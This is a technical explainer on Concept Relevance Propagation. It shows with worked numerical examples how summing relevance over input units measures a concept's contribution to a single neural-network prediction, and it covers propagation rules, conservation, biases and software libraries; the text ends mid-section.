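# Summing relevance over input units to measure how much a concept contributes to one prediction

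## Why a heatmap does not say how much each concept mattered

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) explains individual predictions of a neural network in terms of features the network represents internally, such as fur or a dotted texture. It starts from the network's output for one input, such as the score for "dog" on a photograph, and traces that score back to the pixels through a single chosen feature. Adding up the amounts assigned to all the pixels gives one number, the feature's contribution to the prediction. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

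CRP belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that studies why trained models give the outputs they do. The field often uses heatmaps, pictures of the input in which colour marks how much each pixel counted for or against the output. A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not which feature the network used there or how much that feature counted compared with the others. Summing a concept's relevance over the pixels is an attempt to measure how much that concept contributed to one prediction.

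### Layers, channels and logits

A deep neural network consists of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. A common choice is the rectifier, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody has chosen the weights with a meaning in mind.

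There are also too many of these numbers for anyone to read the reason for a prediction directly off them. VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier on which Achtibat and colleagues ran many of their experiments, has 16 layers and 138 million weights. Samek, Arras and colleagues report in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that it takes about 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one image of 224 by 224 pixels.

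Most layers of such an image classifier are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies a set of filters to the output of the previous layer. Each filter is a small block of weights that computes the same weighted sum at every position. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel, so a layer with 512 filters produces 512 channels. Each channel is a coarse map of where the image matches its filter.

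The last layer has one unit per class. Each unit's raw value is the logit for its class, and a final step called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The explanations discussed here start from the logit, which Samek and colleagues interpret as the total evidence for the class. A probability does not measure this, because the probability of "dog" also rises when the evidence for "cat" falls.

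### Reading a channel as a concept

Researchers often treat a channel as a concept, for two reasons. First, a filter applies the same weights everywhere, so its channel measures the same pattern at every position in the image, and it makes sense to treat all positions of the channel as one thing. Second, Achtibat and colleagues cite many studies in which units of trained networks responded to things that people can name, although nobody had trained the networks to represent them. Units in lower layers respond to edges and textures, and units in higher layers respond to whole objects or even more abstract notions.

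Neither reason proves that one channel equals one concept. Weight sharing guarantees that a channel measures the same pattern everywhere, but people may have no word for that pattern, and other channels may measure it too. Achtibat and colleagues introduce the one-to-one pairing as a simplification, and write elsewhere in the paper that sets of filters, in general, encode a concept. Their "fur" is a name for channel 274 in one layer of VGG-16, so a score for "fur" is first of all a score for that channel. For a bird classifier, they chose labels such as "red spot" and "black eyes" from their own reading of example images, which they admit is subjective.

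### What relevance is

The idea of a contribution is easiest to see in a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant:

f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + b

Here the contribution of input i is its term in the sum, w_i x_i. It is zero if the feature is absent (x_i = 0), or if the feature is present but the model does not use it (w_i = 0). Its sign shows whether the input counts for or against the class. In an example from Samek and colleagues, a model separates urban scenes from all others. Buildings and cars would receive positive values, and trees would receive negative ones because they count against the class "urban".

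Relevance extends this idea to nonlinear networks. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) tried to write the output f(x) as a sum of terms called relevances, one per pixel. Positive relevance is evidence that the structure in question is present, and negative relevance is evidence against it.

A deep network does not directly provide such a sum, because its output combines the inputs in a complicated way. For some functions, it is even hard to define what each input contributes separately. In f(x, y) = x · y, for example, each input matters only in combination with the other. We can get around this by explaining the network one layer at a time. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum before applying its non-linear function, and the linear method works for that sum.

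### The rule of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), the method that Bach and colleagues built on this observation, passes the output value back through the network one layer at a time. It needs the activations from the ordinary forward pass. If unit i in one layer has activation a_i, and the weight from i to unit j in the next layer is w_ij, then the contribution of i to j is

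z_ij = a_i w_ij

and the total at j is the sum of these contributions, z_j = Σ_i z_ij. (Most units also add a constant, the bias, which the simplest form of the rule leaves out.)

The backward pass begins at the output. The unit for the class of interest receives its own logit as its relevance, and all other output units receive zero. From there on, every unit j that holds a relevance R_j divides it among its inputs in proportion to what each of them contributed:

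R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Each input i may feed many units in the next layer, and it adds up what it receives from all of them:

R_i = Σ_j R_i←j

Relevance passes through the non-linear function unchanged. Repeating the two steps down to the first layer gives one relevance value per pixel. Each unit passes on exactly as much relevance as it received, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, which is called conservation.

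As an example, a toy network has three pixels with the values 1, 1 and 2, and two hidden units, which stand for "fur" and "eye". The fur unit has weight 1 on every pixel, so its activation is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The eye unit has the weights 3, −1 and 0, so its activation is 3 − 1 + 0 = 2. The output unit for "dog" multiplies the fur activation by 1.5 and the eye activation by 2, so the logit is 6 + 4 = 10.

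In the backward pass, the fur unit receives a relevance of 6 and the eye unit a relevance of 4. The pixels contributed to the fur unit's total in the proportions 1 : 1 : 2, so it passes back 1.5, 1.5 and 3. They contributed 3, −1 and 0 to the eye unit's total of 2, so it multiplies its relevance of 4 by 3/2, −1/2 and 0, and passes back 6, −2 and 0.

| | From the fur unit | From the eye unit | Relevance of the pixel |
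|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Pixel 2 | 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Pixel 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The second pixel receives a negative share from the eye unit because it lowered that unit's total, while the unit counted in favour of "dog". Bach and colleagues describe this as a general property of the rule, in which the sign of the relevance flips whenever an input's contribution has the opposite sign to the total of the unit above it.

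*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) credits Landecker and colleagues with proposing the propagation approach behind LRP for hierarchical networks, before Bach and colleagues introduced it for deep convolutional ones. The 2015 paper defines LRP by a set of constraints on the relevances, which several rules satisfy besides the formula above. One rule in that paper adds a small stabilising term to z_j to keep the result from becoming extremely large when z_j is close to zero. Later work added more rules, such as one for a first layer that receives pixel values. All these rules are based on the proportional rule, and practitioners now usually apply different ones to different parts of a network.

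### What the heatmap leaves out

An LRP heatmap displays the last column of the table but not the two before it, usually with red for positive and blue for negative values. The fur unit carried 6 of the 10 points of the logit and the eye unit only 4, but the first pixel, which lies on the dog's eye, is by far the strongest in the heatmap. This is because the eye's relevance falls on one pixel while the fur's spreads over three. A reader who knew where the first pixel lay would naturally conclude that the eye was the main reason for the prediction. The reader could not recover each unit's contribution from the heatmap, since countless other pairs of columns add up to the same totals.

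Achtibat and colleagues describe an ordinary heatmap as a weighted superposition of the maps for individual concepts. In their example, VGG-16 classifies a photograph of a dog, and the ordinary heatmap shows the eye in bright red. Separating the relevance by concept shows that "fur" contributed more to "dog" than "eye" did. The relevance of "fur" is spread thinly over a large area of the coat, whereas the relevance of "eye" and "snout" is concentrated in small regions, and some of each falls on the dog's eye. Brightness in a heatmap measures relevance per pixel, so it is a poor guide to a concept's total relevance.

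A classifier of bird species shows a similar pattern. Its heatmaps almost always mark the head or upper body, whatever the species. For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the heatmap marks the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether the stripe's colour or its shape mattered, or how the head compares with the plumage in importance. Splitting the relevance by channel showed that the most relevant feature for this prediction was a dotted texture on the bird's torso. A user who saw only the heatmap might instead conclude that the model identifies flickers by the head.

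A third example is a model that estimates age from photographs of faces. Its heatmaps for three photographs all highlight the eye region, although the predicted ages are 3 to 7, 25 to 32, and over 60. Based on the separated maps, the paper attributes the first prediction to large irises and round eyes, and the last to heavy wrinkles around the eyes.

These pictures are weak evidence of how often a heatmap misleads, because CRP's developers selected them. The superposition itself can be established without them, since it follows from the rule. Each pixel's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the units above it, and that sum does not show how much each unit contributed.

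LRP already avoids one version of this problem by setting every output unit except the chosen one to zero at the start of the backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues show why this matters with a classifier of handwritten digits. If all ten outputs send back relevance at once, the maps for the ten digits are superimposed, and a red pixel no longer indicates evidence for any particular digit. CRP applies the same selection to the hidden layers, letting relevance through only at the chosen channel. Montavon and colleagues had already noted in their 2017 tutorial that one could filter relevance in this way, so that a map includes only what flows through a certain neuron or channel. The 2022 paper added a general notation for these filters, ways of finding out what a channel represents, and the use of the resulting sum as a measure of the concept's importance.

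LRP already computes a relevance for every hidden unit before it reaches the pixels, but most earlier work ignored these values as a by-product. According to Achtibat and colleagues, this is because a hidden unit's score is of little use to someone who does not know what the unit represents.

### Two meanings of "global"

The word "global" in the CRP paper is easy to misread. In explainable artificial intelligence, a "local" explanation usually concerns a single prediction, and a "global" one concerns what a model has learned in general, across a whole dataset. Achtibat and colleagues also use the two words within a single image. They call a concept's relevance "global" when it is summed over the whole sample, and "local" when it is summed over a chosen region, such as the dog's head. Their "global" concept importance, here called the concept score, is therefore a local explanation in the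 usual sense, because it concerns one output for one input.

A concept's importance can vary widely from one input to the next, so its average importance may differ from its importance for a single prediction. Samek and colleagues note that a model may use an input feature in one case and not in another, even when the feature is present in both. A channel that responds to watermarks might average close to zero over a million photographs and still contribute a good part of the logit for the one photograph that has a watermark. "Fur" may rank high on average among pictures of dogs but contribute nothing to the score for a hairless dog.

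## Computing the score for one concept

Because a concept's importance changes from one input to the next, CRP computes the concept score separately for every prediction. The software first runs a forward pass and stores every unit's activation. The user then chooses an output, such as the logit for "dog", and LRP passes this logit back as relevance to the units of layer l, the layer that contains the concept. CRP sets the relevance of all channels in this layer except the chosen one to zero and continues the backward pass to the input. The input units' relevances form a map for this one concept, and their sum is the concept score.

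### The masked rule

In plain LRP, unit j passes the share (z_ij / z_j) · R_j of its relevance to its input i. Achtibat and colleagues add a factor to this rule that switches units on or off:

R_i←j(x | θ ∪ θ_l) = (z_ij / z_j) · Σ_{c ∈ θ_l} δ_jc · R_j(x | θ)

Here x is the input to the network, and j is a unit in layer l. The condition set lists the outputs and concepts through which relevance may pass. Its part θ applies to the layers above l, and θ_l applies to layer l. The Kronecker delta δ_jc equals 1 if j is the unit c, and 0 otherwise. The sum over c is therefore 1 for units in θ_l, which distribute their relevance as in LRP, and 0 for all other units in the layer, which distribute none. If the user names no concept for a layer, this factor is set to 1 for all its units.

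In a convolutional layer, the condition specifies a channel, and the mask keeps the relevance at every position in that channel. The software multiplies the relevances by the mask, which is an array of zeros and ones. A masked pass takes about as long as an ordinary one.

The mask acts only on R_j. The contributions z_ij and the totals z_j keep their values from the forward pass, in which all concepts were active. CRP therefore divides up the output that the network produced, and does not rerun the network to find what the output would be without the concept.

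In symbols, the concept score is

R(x | θ) = Σ_i R_i(x | θ)

The index i runs over all input units. In a colour image, each pixel has three values, and the sum includes all three. Achtibat and colleagues allow the same sum in any layer "where θ has taken full effect", meaning after the relevance has passed every mask. The total is the same in each of these layers because relevance is conserved.

### A network with two concepts

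A small network without biases shows the whole computation. It has two inputs, x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and two hidden units, A and B, which stand for two concepts:

h_A = 2·x1 + x2 = 4

h_B = −x1 + x2 = 1

f = h_A + 2·h_B = 6

Both hidden totals are positive, so a ReLU would leave them unchanged. A contributes 4 to the output and B contributes 2, and these are their relevances.

To compute the map for A, we use a mask that sets B's relevance to zero. The inputs x1 and x2 each contributed 2 to A's total of 4, so each receives half of A's relevance. For B's map, the mask sets A's relevance to zero. Input x1 contributed −1 to B's total of 1, and x2 contributed 2. Since B's relevance is 2, x1 receives −1 × 2 = −2 and x2 receives 2 × 2 = 4.

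| | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map for A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Map for B | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Ordinary heatmap | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The ordinary heatmap gives x1 a relevance of zero, which is correct for the output as a whole because f simplifies to 3·x2. But half of A's activation comes from x1, and the heatmap doesn't show this because B subtracts the same amount. The concept scores describe how this network arrives at 6. A different network could compute 3·x2 directly with a single hidden unit, and it would have the same heatmap but different concept scores.

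### Combining conditions

A condition set can include several concepts. Within one layer, the conditions work like a logical OR, because relevance passes if it goes through any of the units in the set. If the set includes both A and B, the score is 4 + 2 = 6.

Conditions in different layers work like a logical AND. Choosing the output sets a condition in the last layer, so the set {dog, fur} keeps only the relevance that starts at the "dog" logit and passes through the "fur" channel in an earlier layer. In the small network, the entry of 2 for x1 in A's map is the relevance that passes through both A and x1.

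These logical terms describe the paths that relevance takes, not what is in the image. An OR of two concepts with scores of 4 and −4 has a total score of zero, although both concepts affected the output. An AND of two important concepts also scores zero if the network uses them along separate paths.

Setting conditions in several layers can show what a concept consists of. Achtibat and colleagues did this for a channel in VGG-16 that they named "animal on branch", using a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird. They let relevance through this channel only and summed what arrived at each channel in the layers below. Much of it went to channels for horizontal pieces of wood and for colourful feathers. These lower scores divide up relevance already counted for "animal on branch", so adding the score for "colourful feathers" to the score for "animal on branch" would count some relevance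 twice.

### Reading the score at the concept's own layer

The scores of A and B are the relevances of the two hidden units, 4 and 2, so they were known before any relevance reached the inputs. In a large network, a channel's score can also be computed before relevance reaches the inputs, by summing the channel's relevance over all its positions in layer l. This requires no mask, and a single LRP pass from the chosen output gives the score of every channel in every layer.

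As Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute whose researchers developed CRP, describes the procedure, the ordinary backward pass first determines the relevance of each concept, and a second pass, restricted to one concept, then locates that concept in the input. The positions within the channel give a rough location, but a late convolutional layer of VGG-16 has only 14 by 14 positions for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Passing the relevance on to the input gives a finer map.

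Computing a separate map for each concept requires masks, because an ordinary pass mixes the relevance of all concepts as soon as the pass leaves layer l. A score for a combination of concepts in different layers requires a mask in the upper layer for the same reason.

Computing the maps is also the slower part. Achtibat and colleagues measured the time on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017. The ordinary pass and the maps for the few most relevant channels together took less than a second, while separate maps for all 512 channels of one VGG-16 layer took 11.6 seconds. Ranking the channels first and computing maps only for the top ones therefore makes sense, and the paper mostly chooses its condition sets this way.

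### Scores for part of the image

Once a map exists, the sum can also cover only a part of the input. For a region I, which may be any set of input units, the regional score is

R_I(x | θ) = Σ_{i ∈ I} R_i(x | θ)

In the small network, a region that contains only x2 gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 4. A still leads by 4 to 2 overall because B's score at x1 is negative. If several regions cover the whole input without overlapping, a concept's regional scores add up to its concept score.

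Achtibat and colleagues use regional scores to draw a "concept atlas". They divide the image into small patches of similar neighbouring pixels, compute every channel's score in each patch, and colour the patch by its highest-scoring channel. A pattern over the colour marks the second-highest. In the atlas for the Northern Flicker, the "red spot" channel scores highest at the head, as expected, and second-highest at the tail, where the feathers have a red stripe.

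A regional score can also reveal concepts that are easy to miss in a ranking for the whole image. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the ordinary heatmap for "tabby cat" showed a little relevance on some flowers at the bottom. The top two channels in that region were for flowerpots (6.1% of the region's relevance) and pasture (5.4%). The network was using vegetation, to a small extent, as evidence for a cat.

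Regional scores depend on the propagation rule more than the total does. For VGG-16 and the ResNets, another family of image classifiers, Achtibat and colleagues combine several rules. In most convolutional layers they use the z⁺ rule, which gives relevance only to inputs with a positive contribution. In the first layer they use the flat rule, which divides a unit's relevance equally among all its inputs. The effect is easy to see if we apply each rule to the hidden units of the small network:

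| Rule below the hidden layer | Map for A | Map for B | Leader at x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2, 2 | −2, 4 | B, by 4 to 2 |
| z⁺ | 2, 2 | 0, 2 | Neither, 2 to 2 |
| Flat | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | A, by 2 to 1 |

The concept scores are 4 and 2 in every row because the rules below layer l only determine how the relevance is distributed. The ranking of the concepts at x2 changes from row to row. A claim that one concept dominates a region therefore needs more caution than a claim about the whole image, and should be reported with the rule used.

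### Signed and absolute sums

The concept score is a signed sum, and a negative score means the concept counted against the chosen output. Achtibat and colleagues found a clear example among channels that respond to buttons and keys. On a photograph of a remote control, a channel for keyboard layouts was active but received negative relevance for the class "remote control", while two channels for round buttons received mostly positive relevance. The signs were almost reversed for the class "laptop computer" on a photograph of a laptop.

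Positive and negative relevance can also cancel within a single channel. A channel with a relevance of 5 at one position and −4 at another has a score of 1, just like a channel with a relevance of 1 at a single position. Both scores are correct as net contributions, but the first channel was much more involved in the prediction. Adding up the positive and negative relevance separately shows this difference.

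Adding up absolute values instead gives a result that is hard to interpret, because it depends on both the layer and the rule. In the small network, the absolute values at the hidden layer are 4 for A and 2 for B. In the input maps they add up to 4 for A and 6 for B, which reverses the order of the two concepts. B's sum grows because the proportional rule splits its 2 into −2 and 4 at the input. Under the z⁺ rule, B's absolute sum at the input would still be 2.

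This matters when someone computes a score from a finished heatmap. *Visualizing Results*, part of the manual for Zennit, a software library that implements LRP, explains that heatmaps commonly combine the colour channels of each pixel by a sum or an absolute sum. An absolute sum shows where relevance lies, but adding up the pixels of a heatmap made this way does not give the concept score.

Absolute values are more useful in the denominator, when one wants to express scores as shares. Suppose the small network had a third concept, C, with a relevance of −3, which would reduce the logit to 3. Dividing by the logit would give A a share of 133%, B 67% and C −100%. Dividing by the sum of the absolute scores, 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, gives 44%, 22% and −33%. Achtibat and colleagues define a normalisation of this second kind:

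R_norm(x | θ_c) = R(x | θ_c) / Σ_k |R_k(x | θ_c)|

The result always lies between −1 and 1, but its size depends on what the index k counts. A channel with relevance 5 at one position and −4 at another adds 1 to the denominator if k runs over channels, but 9 if k runs over single units. Two results are therefore comparable only if k counts the same thing in both.

In one example from the paper, a VGG-16 network classified a photograph as "tabby cat". The most relevant channel in one late layer responded to cat-like features and had 5.8% of the total relevance. The layer has 512 channels, so an equal share would be about 0.2%. The leading channel had roughly thirty times that share but still accounted for only a small part of the prediction.

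### The starting value

Each step of the backward pass multiplies relevance by fixed factors, so every relevance in the network is proportional to the starting value. Achtibat and colleagues recommend starting with the logit. The scores are then in the same units as the logit, and in the small network, A accounts for 4 of the logit's 6 points.

Software does not always follow this convention. The introductory example in Zennit's *Getting started* places a 1 at the chosen output. A would then score 2/3 and B would score 1/3. The ranking is the same, but the scores are now fractions of the logit.

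The starting value matters more when the logit is negative. If the output of the small network were −h_A − 2·h_B = −6, both concepts would count against the class. Starting from −6 gives them scores of −4 and −2, but starting from 1 gives them 2/3 and 1/3 again, which have the wrong sign. Negative logits are not unusual for classes to which a network assigns a low probability, so an explanation of why a network did not predict a class should start from the logit.

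Because the calculation starts from the logit, a concept can also have a higher score in one image but a larger share of the logit in another. For example, a score of 4 in an image with a logit of 6 is a share of 67%, while a score of 1.6 in an image with a logit of 2 is a share of 80%. The score measures the concept's contribution in points of the logit, and the share measures its weight relative to the rest of the evidence.

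When choosing images to illustrate a channel, Achtibat and colleagues normally rank them by unnormalised relevance, which favours images that the network classifies with confidence. For a bird classifier, however, they also wanted examples from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of all kinds. The classifier had low outputs for most of these, so they rarely ranked near the top. With normalised relevance, more of them appeared among the examples. They warn that normalising also removes a useful filter, because low confidence often means that an image is a poor illustration.

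The *Latent Feature Attribution* example in LXT, a library that applies LRP to language models, rescales relevance in another way. It starts from the highest logit, adds up the hidden relevance for each token (a word or part of a word), and divides the sums in each layer by the largest absolute value in that layer. This makes the picture readable, but the rescaled values no longer add up to the logit, and their sizes cannot be compared between layers.

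### Sum, maximum and relevance per pixel

In the dog photograph, "fur" has the larger sum although "eye" has the brighter map. The average relevance per pixel is a poor measure of contribution because it also depends on how many pixels one counts as part of the concept. If the relevance of "eye" lay on 100 pixels, including another 100 pixels with no relevance would halve the average without changing the sum. The average is more useful for finding small regions with concentrated relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues use a threshold on relevance density to remove weak regions from a concept atlas.

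The paper also uses the maximum, but to choose example images. Ranking images by a channel's summed activation tends to find images in which the concept appears in many places, while ranking them by the highest single activation tends to find a small, strong occurrence, which can be hard to recognise in a large picture. The paper defines the same two criteria for relevance.

The maximum has the same weakness as the absolute sum when used to measure how much a concept contributed. In the small network, the highest value is 4 for A and 2 for B at the hidden layer, but 2 for A and 4 for B at the input. Maxima also do not add up to a meaningful total, so they cannot show what part of the logit a concept accounts for.

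Colour scales can make the comparison harder still. Achtibat and colleagues usually divide each heatmap by its own largest absolute value, so that the strongest pixel has the value 1 or −1. The map for A then becomes (1, 1) and the map for B becomes (−0.5, 1). Adding the scaled values would give 2 and 0.5, a ratio of 4 to 1 instead of the correct 2 to 1, so the sum has to come before the scaling. When they compare the maps of the four button channels, they divide all four by the same maximum, which preserves the ratios.

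### Software

The CRP developers published zennit-crp, a Python library that extends Zennit and works with models in the neural network framework PyTorch. The library's PyPI download page, *Concept Relevance Propagation and Relevance Maximization*, has a short introduction that shows both ways of using the method. The user writes a condition set that names output 1 and channel 50 in the layer "features.27", and sets the library to record the relevance in all layers. One call returns the heatmap for this condition set and the recorded values. A second command computes the relative importance of every channel in another layer, "features.40", and the user can sort the channels by the result.

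Layer "features.40" is closer to the output than "features.27", so the backward pass reaches it before the mask has any effect. The ranking therefore covers everything that contributed to output 1. For a layer below "features.27", the same command would rank channels only by their part in the relevance of channel 50. To get ordinary concept scores for that lower layer, a user has to run the pass again without the condition on channel 50.

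Julia-XAI's *Concept Relevance Propagation* demonstrates the Julia package RelevancePropagation.jl on a small classifier of handwritten digits whose last convolutional layer has 16 channels. The user sets up LRP with a choice of rules, then names a layer and either lists the channels or asks for a number of the most relevant ones. The package returns a separate explanation for each channel. Given several images, it lists the results for all images under the first channel, then for the second, and so on. This order is easy to get wrong when summing the values in each explanation.

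Both libraries treat a whole channel as one concept in these examples. In zennit-crp, users can replace this setting with their own definition, such as a group of channels.

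## Why conservation gives the sum a meaning, and where it fails

Software will return a score for any channel under any propagation rules, but the score is a share of the logit only if the backward pass neither creates nor destroys relevance. The proportional rule guarantees this for layers that only compute weighted sums. Most trained networks also contain biases and normalisation layers, and transformers contain attention, all of which can change the total relevance.

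### Conservation in one layer and in the whole network

Take a layer without biases, in which unit j has the total z_j = Σ_i z_ij. Under the proportional rule, the relevances of all its inputs add up to

Σ_i R_i = Σ_i Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

The order of two finite sums does not affect the result, so we can sum over i first. Neither R_j nor z_j depends on i, and both move in front of the inner sum:

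Σ_i R_i = Σ_j (R_j / z_j) · Σ_i z_ij = Σ_j (R_j / z_j) · z_j = Σ_j R_j

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) calls this argument conservation by sum exchange. It holds for any weights, so it covers convolutions, fully connected layers and average pooling. The division requires that z_j is not zero. This is not a problem in a ReLU network, because a unit with z_j = 0 has an activation of zero, so it contributes nothing to the layer above and receives no relevance to divide.

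The output unit starts with its logit f(x) as its relevance, and repeating the argument layer by layer shows that every layer down to the input has the same total. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit. Under Kirchhoff's law, the current into each node equals the current out of it, so the whole circuit releases as much current as it takes in.

### What follows for concept scores

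A concept's relevance summed over the input units equals its relevance at its own layer. CRP's mask is designed to reduce the total, but the conservation proof still applies to the remaining relevance below the mask. A user can therefore read the score at layer l without continuing the backward pass to the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) measured the relevance of attention heads, which are parallel parts of a transformer layer, by stopping the backward pass at the layer that contained them.

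The scores of all concepts in a layer add up to the output, provided each unit belongs to exactly one concept. For A and B, this is 4 + 2 = 6. If the scores didn't add up to the output, one could still rank the concepts, but it would make no sense to say that A accounts for 4 of the 6 points.

Adding scores from different layers overcounts the output, because the scores in each layer already sum to the whole output. In the small network, the scores in the output, hidden and input layers each total 6. Adding all three totals gives 18, although the output is only 6.

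A skip connection copies a block's input and adds it to the block's result, so some relevance bypasses the units inside the block. If a block's output of 10 consists of 7 from the skip connection and 3 from the block's own channels, the scores of those channels add up to 3. The scores of a set of units add up to the full logit if every path from input to output passes through the set exactly once. The channels of a layer inside a ResNet or transformer block do not meet this condition, so their scores account for only part of the logit.

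### Conservation does not fix the score

A rule can conserve relevance and still give a wrong score. Suppose the output unit of the small network divides its relevance of 6 equally between A and B, even though A contributed 4 to the output and B contributed 2. Each receives 3. If the layer below uses the proportional rule, A's map becomes (1.5, 1.5) and B's becomes (−3, 6). Each map adds up to its concept's score, and the two scores add up to the output. Conservation requires only that these sums match, so it would also allow scores of 100 and −94.

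Conservation gives a single equation for all the scores in a layer. In a layer with 512 channels, 511 scores could take any value, and the last could make up the difference. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), who extend LRP to transformers in *AttnLRP*, note that many rules conserve relevance, but a faithful one must also approximate how the layer's function behaves.

For ReLU networks without biases, there is a good argument that the proportional rule does this. If we multiply the input of such a network by a positive number t, the output also changes by the factor t. As Montavon and colleagues show, these functions satisfy

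f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

The derivative ∂f/∂x_i measures how strongly the output changes with a small change in input i. The proportional rule gives each input its term in this sum. The layers above l form a network of the same kind, so a hidden unit's relevance is its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. This is 4 × 1 = 4 for A and 1 × 2 = 2 for B. Equal division would require a derivative of 3/4 for A, but A's derivative in this network is 1.

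The score's meaning depends on both conservation, which makes the scores add up to the logit, and proportional division, which links each score to what the unit contributed. The score may not predict the effect of removing a concept, because the derivative describes only small changes.

### Biases

A unit's bias also contributes to its output. Change the output of the small network to

f = ReLU(h_A + 2·h_B − 3) = ReLU(4 + 2 − 3) = 3

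The unit now has 3 points of relevance to distribute, and there are several ways to deal with the −3:

| Treatment of the bias | A | B | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the denominator | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| Left out | 2 | 1 | none |
| Divided equally between A and B | 2.5 | 0.5 | none |

With the bias in the denominator, z_j is 3, so A receives (4/3) × 3 = 4, B receives (2/3) × 3 = 2, and the bias receives (−3/3) × 3 = −3. Both concepts keep their earlier scores, which is sensible because their contributions have not changed, but those scores now add up to 6 while the logit is 3. Bach and colleagues treated a bias as one more unit, with an activation of 1 and a weight equal to the bias. In the AttnLRP paper, Achtibat and colleagues follow them and regard the bias's relevance as preserved. On that view, conservation still holds, but only if the sum includes the bias as well as the concepts.

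Leaving the bias out of the denominator means dividing by 4 + 2 = 6. The scores then add up to the logit, but both are half as large. If A and B fed only this one unit, their ratio would stay at 2:1. In a larger network, each unit has its own bias and so its own scaling factor, and these factors can change how concepts compare. Dividing the bias equally between A and B changes the ratio even within one unit, from 2:1 to 5:1.

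Leaving out the bias can also reverse signs, as the AttnLRP paper warns. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 1 and −3 and has a bias of 4, so its total is 2. If its relevance is also 2, the usual formula gives the inputs 1 and −3. Without the bias, the denominator is −2 and the inputs receive −1 and 3, so the input that lowered the total appears to have raised it.

For concept scores, keeping the bias in the denominator seems best, as long as the user also reports how much relevance the biases took. A reported shortfall is easier to interpret than a total that adds up because the biases' relevance was assigned to the concepts.

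### The stabilising term ε

LRP's stabilising term, which keeps relevances from exploding when a unit's total is close to zero, is a small number ε with the same sign as the total:

R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

Adding ε to the denominator loses some relevance. In the original small network, ε = 0.6 changes the denominator at the output from 6 to 6.6. A then receives (4/6.6) × 6 ≈ 3.64 and B receives (2/6.6) × 6 ≈ 1.82, so about 0.55 of the 6 points disappear. The same 9% loss in each of 16 layers would leave only 22% of the relevance at the input.

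In practice, ε is usually far smaller than 0.6. Nishankar and colleagues use 10⁻⁶, which makes almost no difference to a unit with a total of 6. Each unit loses the fraction ε / (|z_j| + ε) of its relevance, so units with smaller totals lose a larger share. If ε = 0.6 applied only at the hidden layer, A, with a total of 4, would lose 13% on the way to the inputs, and B, with a total of 1, would lose 37.5%. Their sums over the inputs would be about 3.48 and 1.25, so the ratio of A's sum to B's would rise from 2 to almost 3. A large ε suppresses noise in heatmaps, but it also reduces the input sums of weakly active concepts more than those of strongly active ones.

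### Batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers. During training, such a layer rescales each channel using the mean and spread of the current batch of examples. Once training is over, it uses fixed values, and for each channel it computes only

y = s · z + t

where s and t are constants. This is a weighted sum with one input and a bias. If a convolution computes z, one can multiply the convolution's weights by s, put the constants into its bias and delete the normalisation layer. The network's outputs stay the same. Researchers call such rewriting canonization.

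Merging the normalisation layer into the convolution matters because some propagation rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. Suppose two inputs contribute 13 and −3 to a weighted sum of 10, and the normalisation layer multiplies this by −1 and adds 12, giving y = 2. Without merging, the z⁺ rule is applied to the convolution alone and gives all the relevance to the first input, which contributed 13. But that input lowered y, because the normalisation layer reverses the sign. After merging, the contributions are −13 and 3, and the z⁺ rule correctly gives relevance to the second input instead.

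Merging does not solve the problem of biases, because the constant 12 is an ordinary bias in the merged layer and can absorb relevance like any other. Even a network whose convolutions have no biases of their own usually gains them through merging.

### Mixed rule sets

A rule conserves relevance if the shares that each unit passes to its inputs add up to 1. The proportional, z⁺ and flat rules all do this when there are no biases and no ε, so a user can mix them without changing the total. The mix can still change a concept's score, because the rules above layer l affect how much relevance the concept receives.

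The small network shows this if we add a third concept C that lowers the output by 3, so that f = 4 + 2 − 3 = 3. The γ rule multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ before distributing the relevance. As γ grows, negative contributions count less, and the rule approaches the z⁺ rule.

| Rule at the output | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (γ = 0) | 4 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| γ = 0.25 | 3.33 | 1.67 | −2 | 3 |
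| z⁺ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

All three rows conserve the total, but in the last one C no longer appears to oppose the class. The z⁺ rule never reverses the sign of relevance. If most of the layers above a channel use this rule, the channel can have a negative score only if negative relevance came from the few layers with other rules. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a concept had no negative effect.

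One reason to accept this is that the plain rule often produces noisy maps in deep image models. The AttnLRP paper reports that the γ rule greatly improves the ranking of image regions in vision transformers, but that γ needs tuning for each model and dataset. Anyone comparing two concept scores should therefore use the same rules for both.

### When the input sum and the layer sum differ

It is now possible to say exactly when the two ways of computing a concept score agree. The position of the loss relative to the concept's layer decides this:

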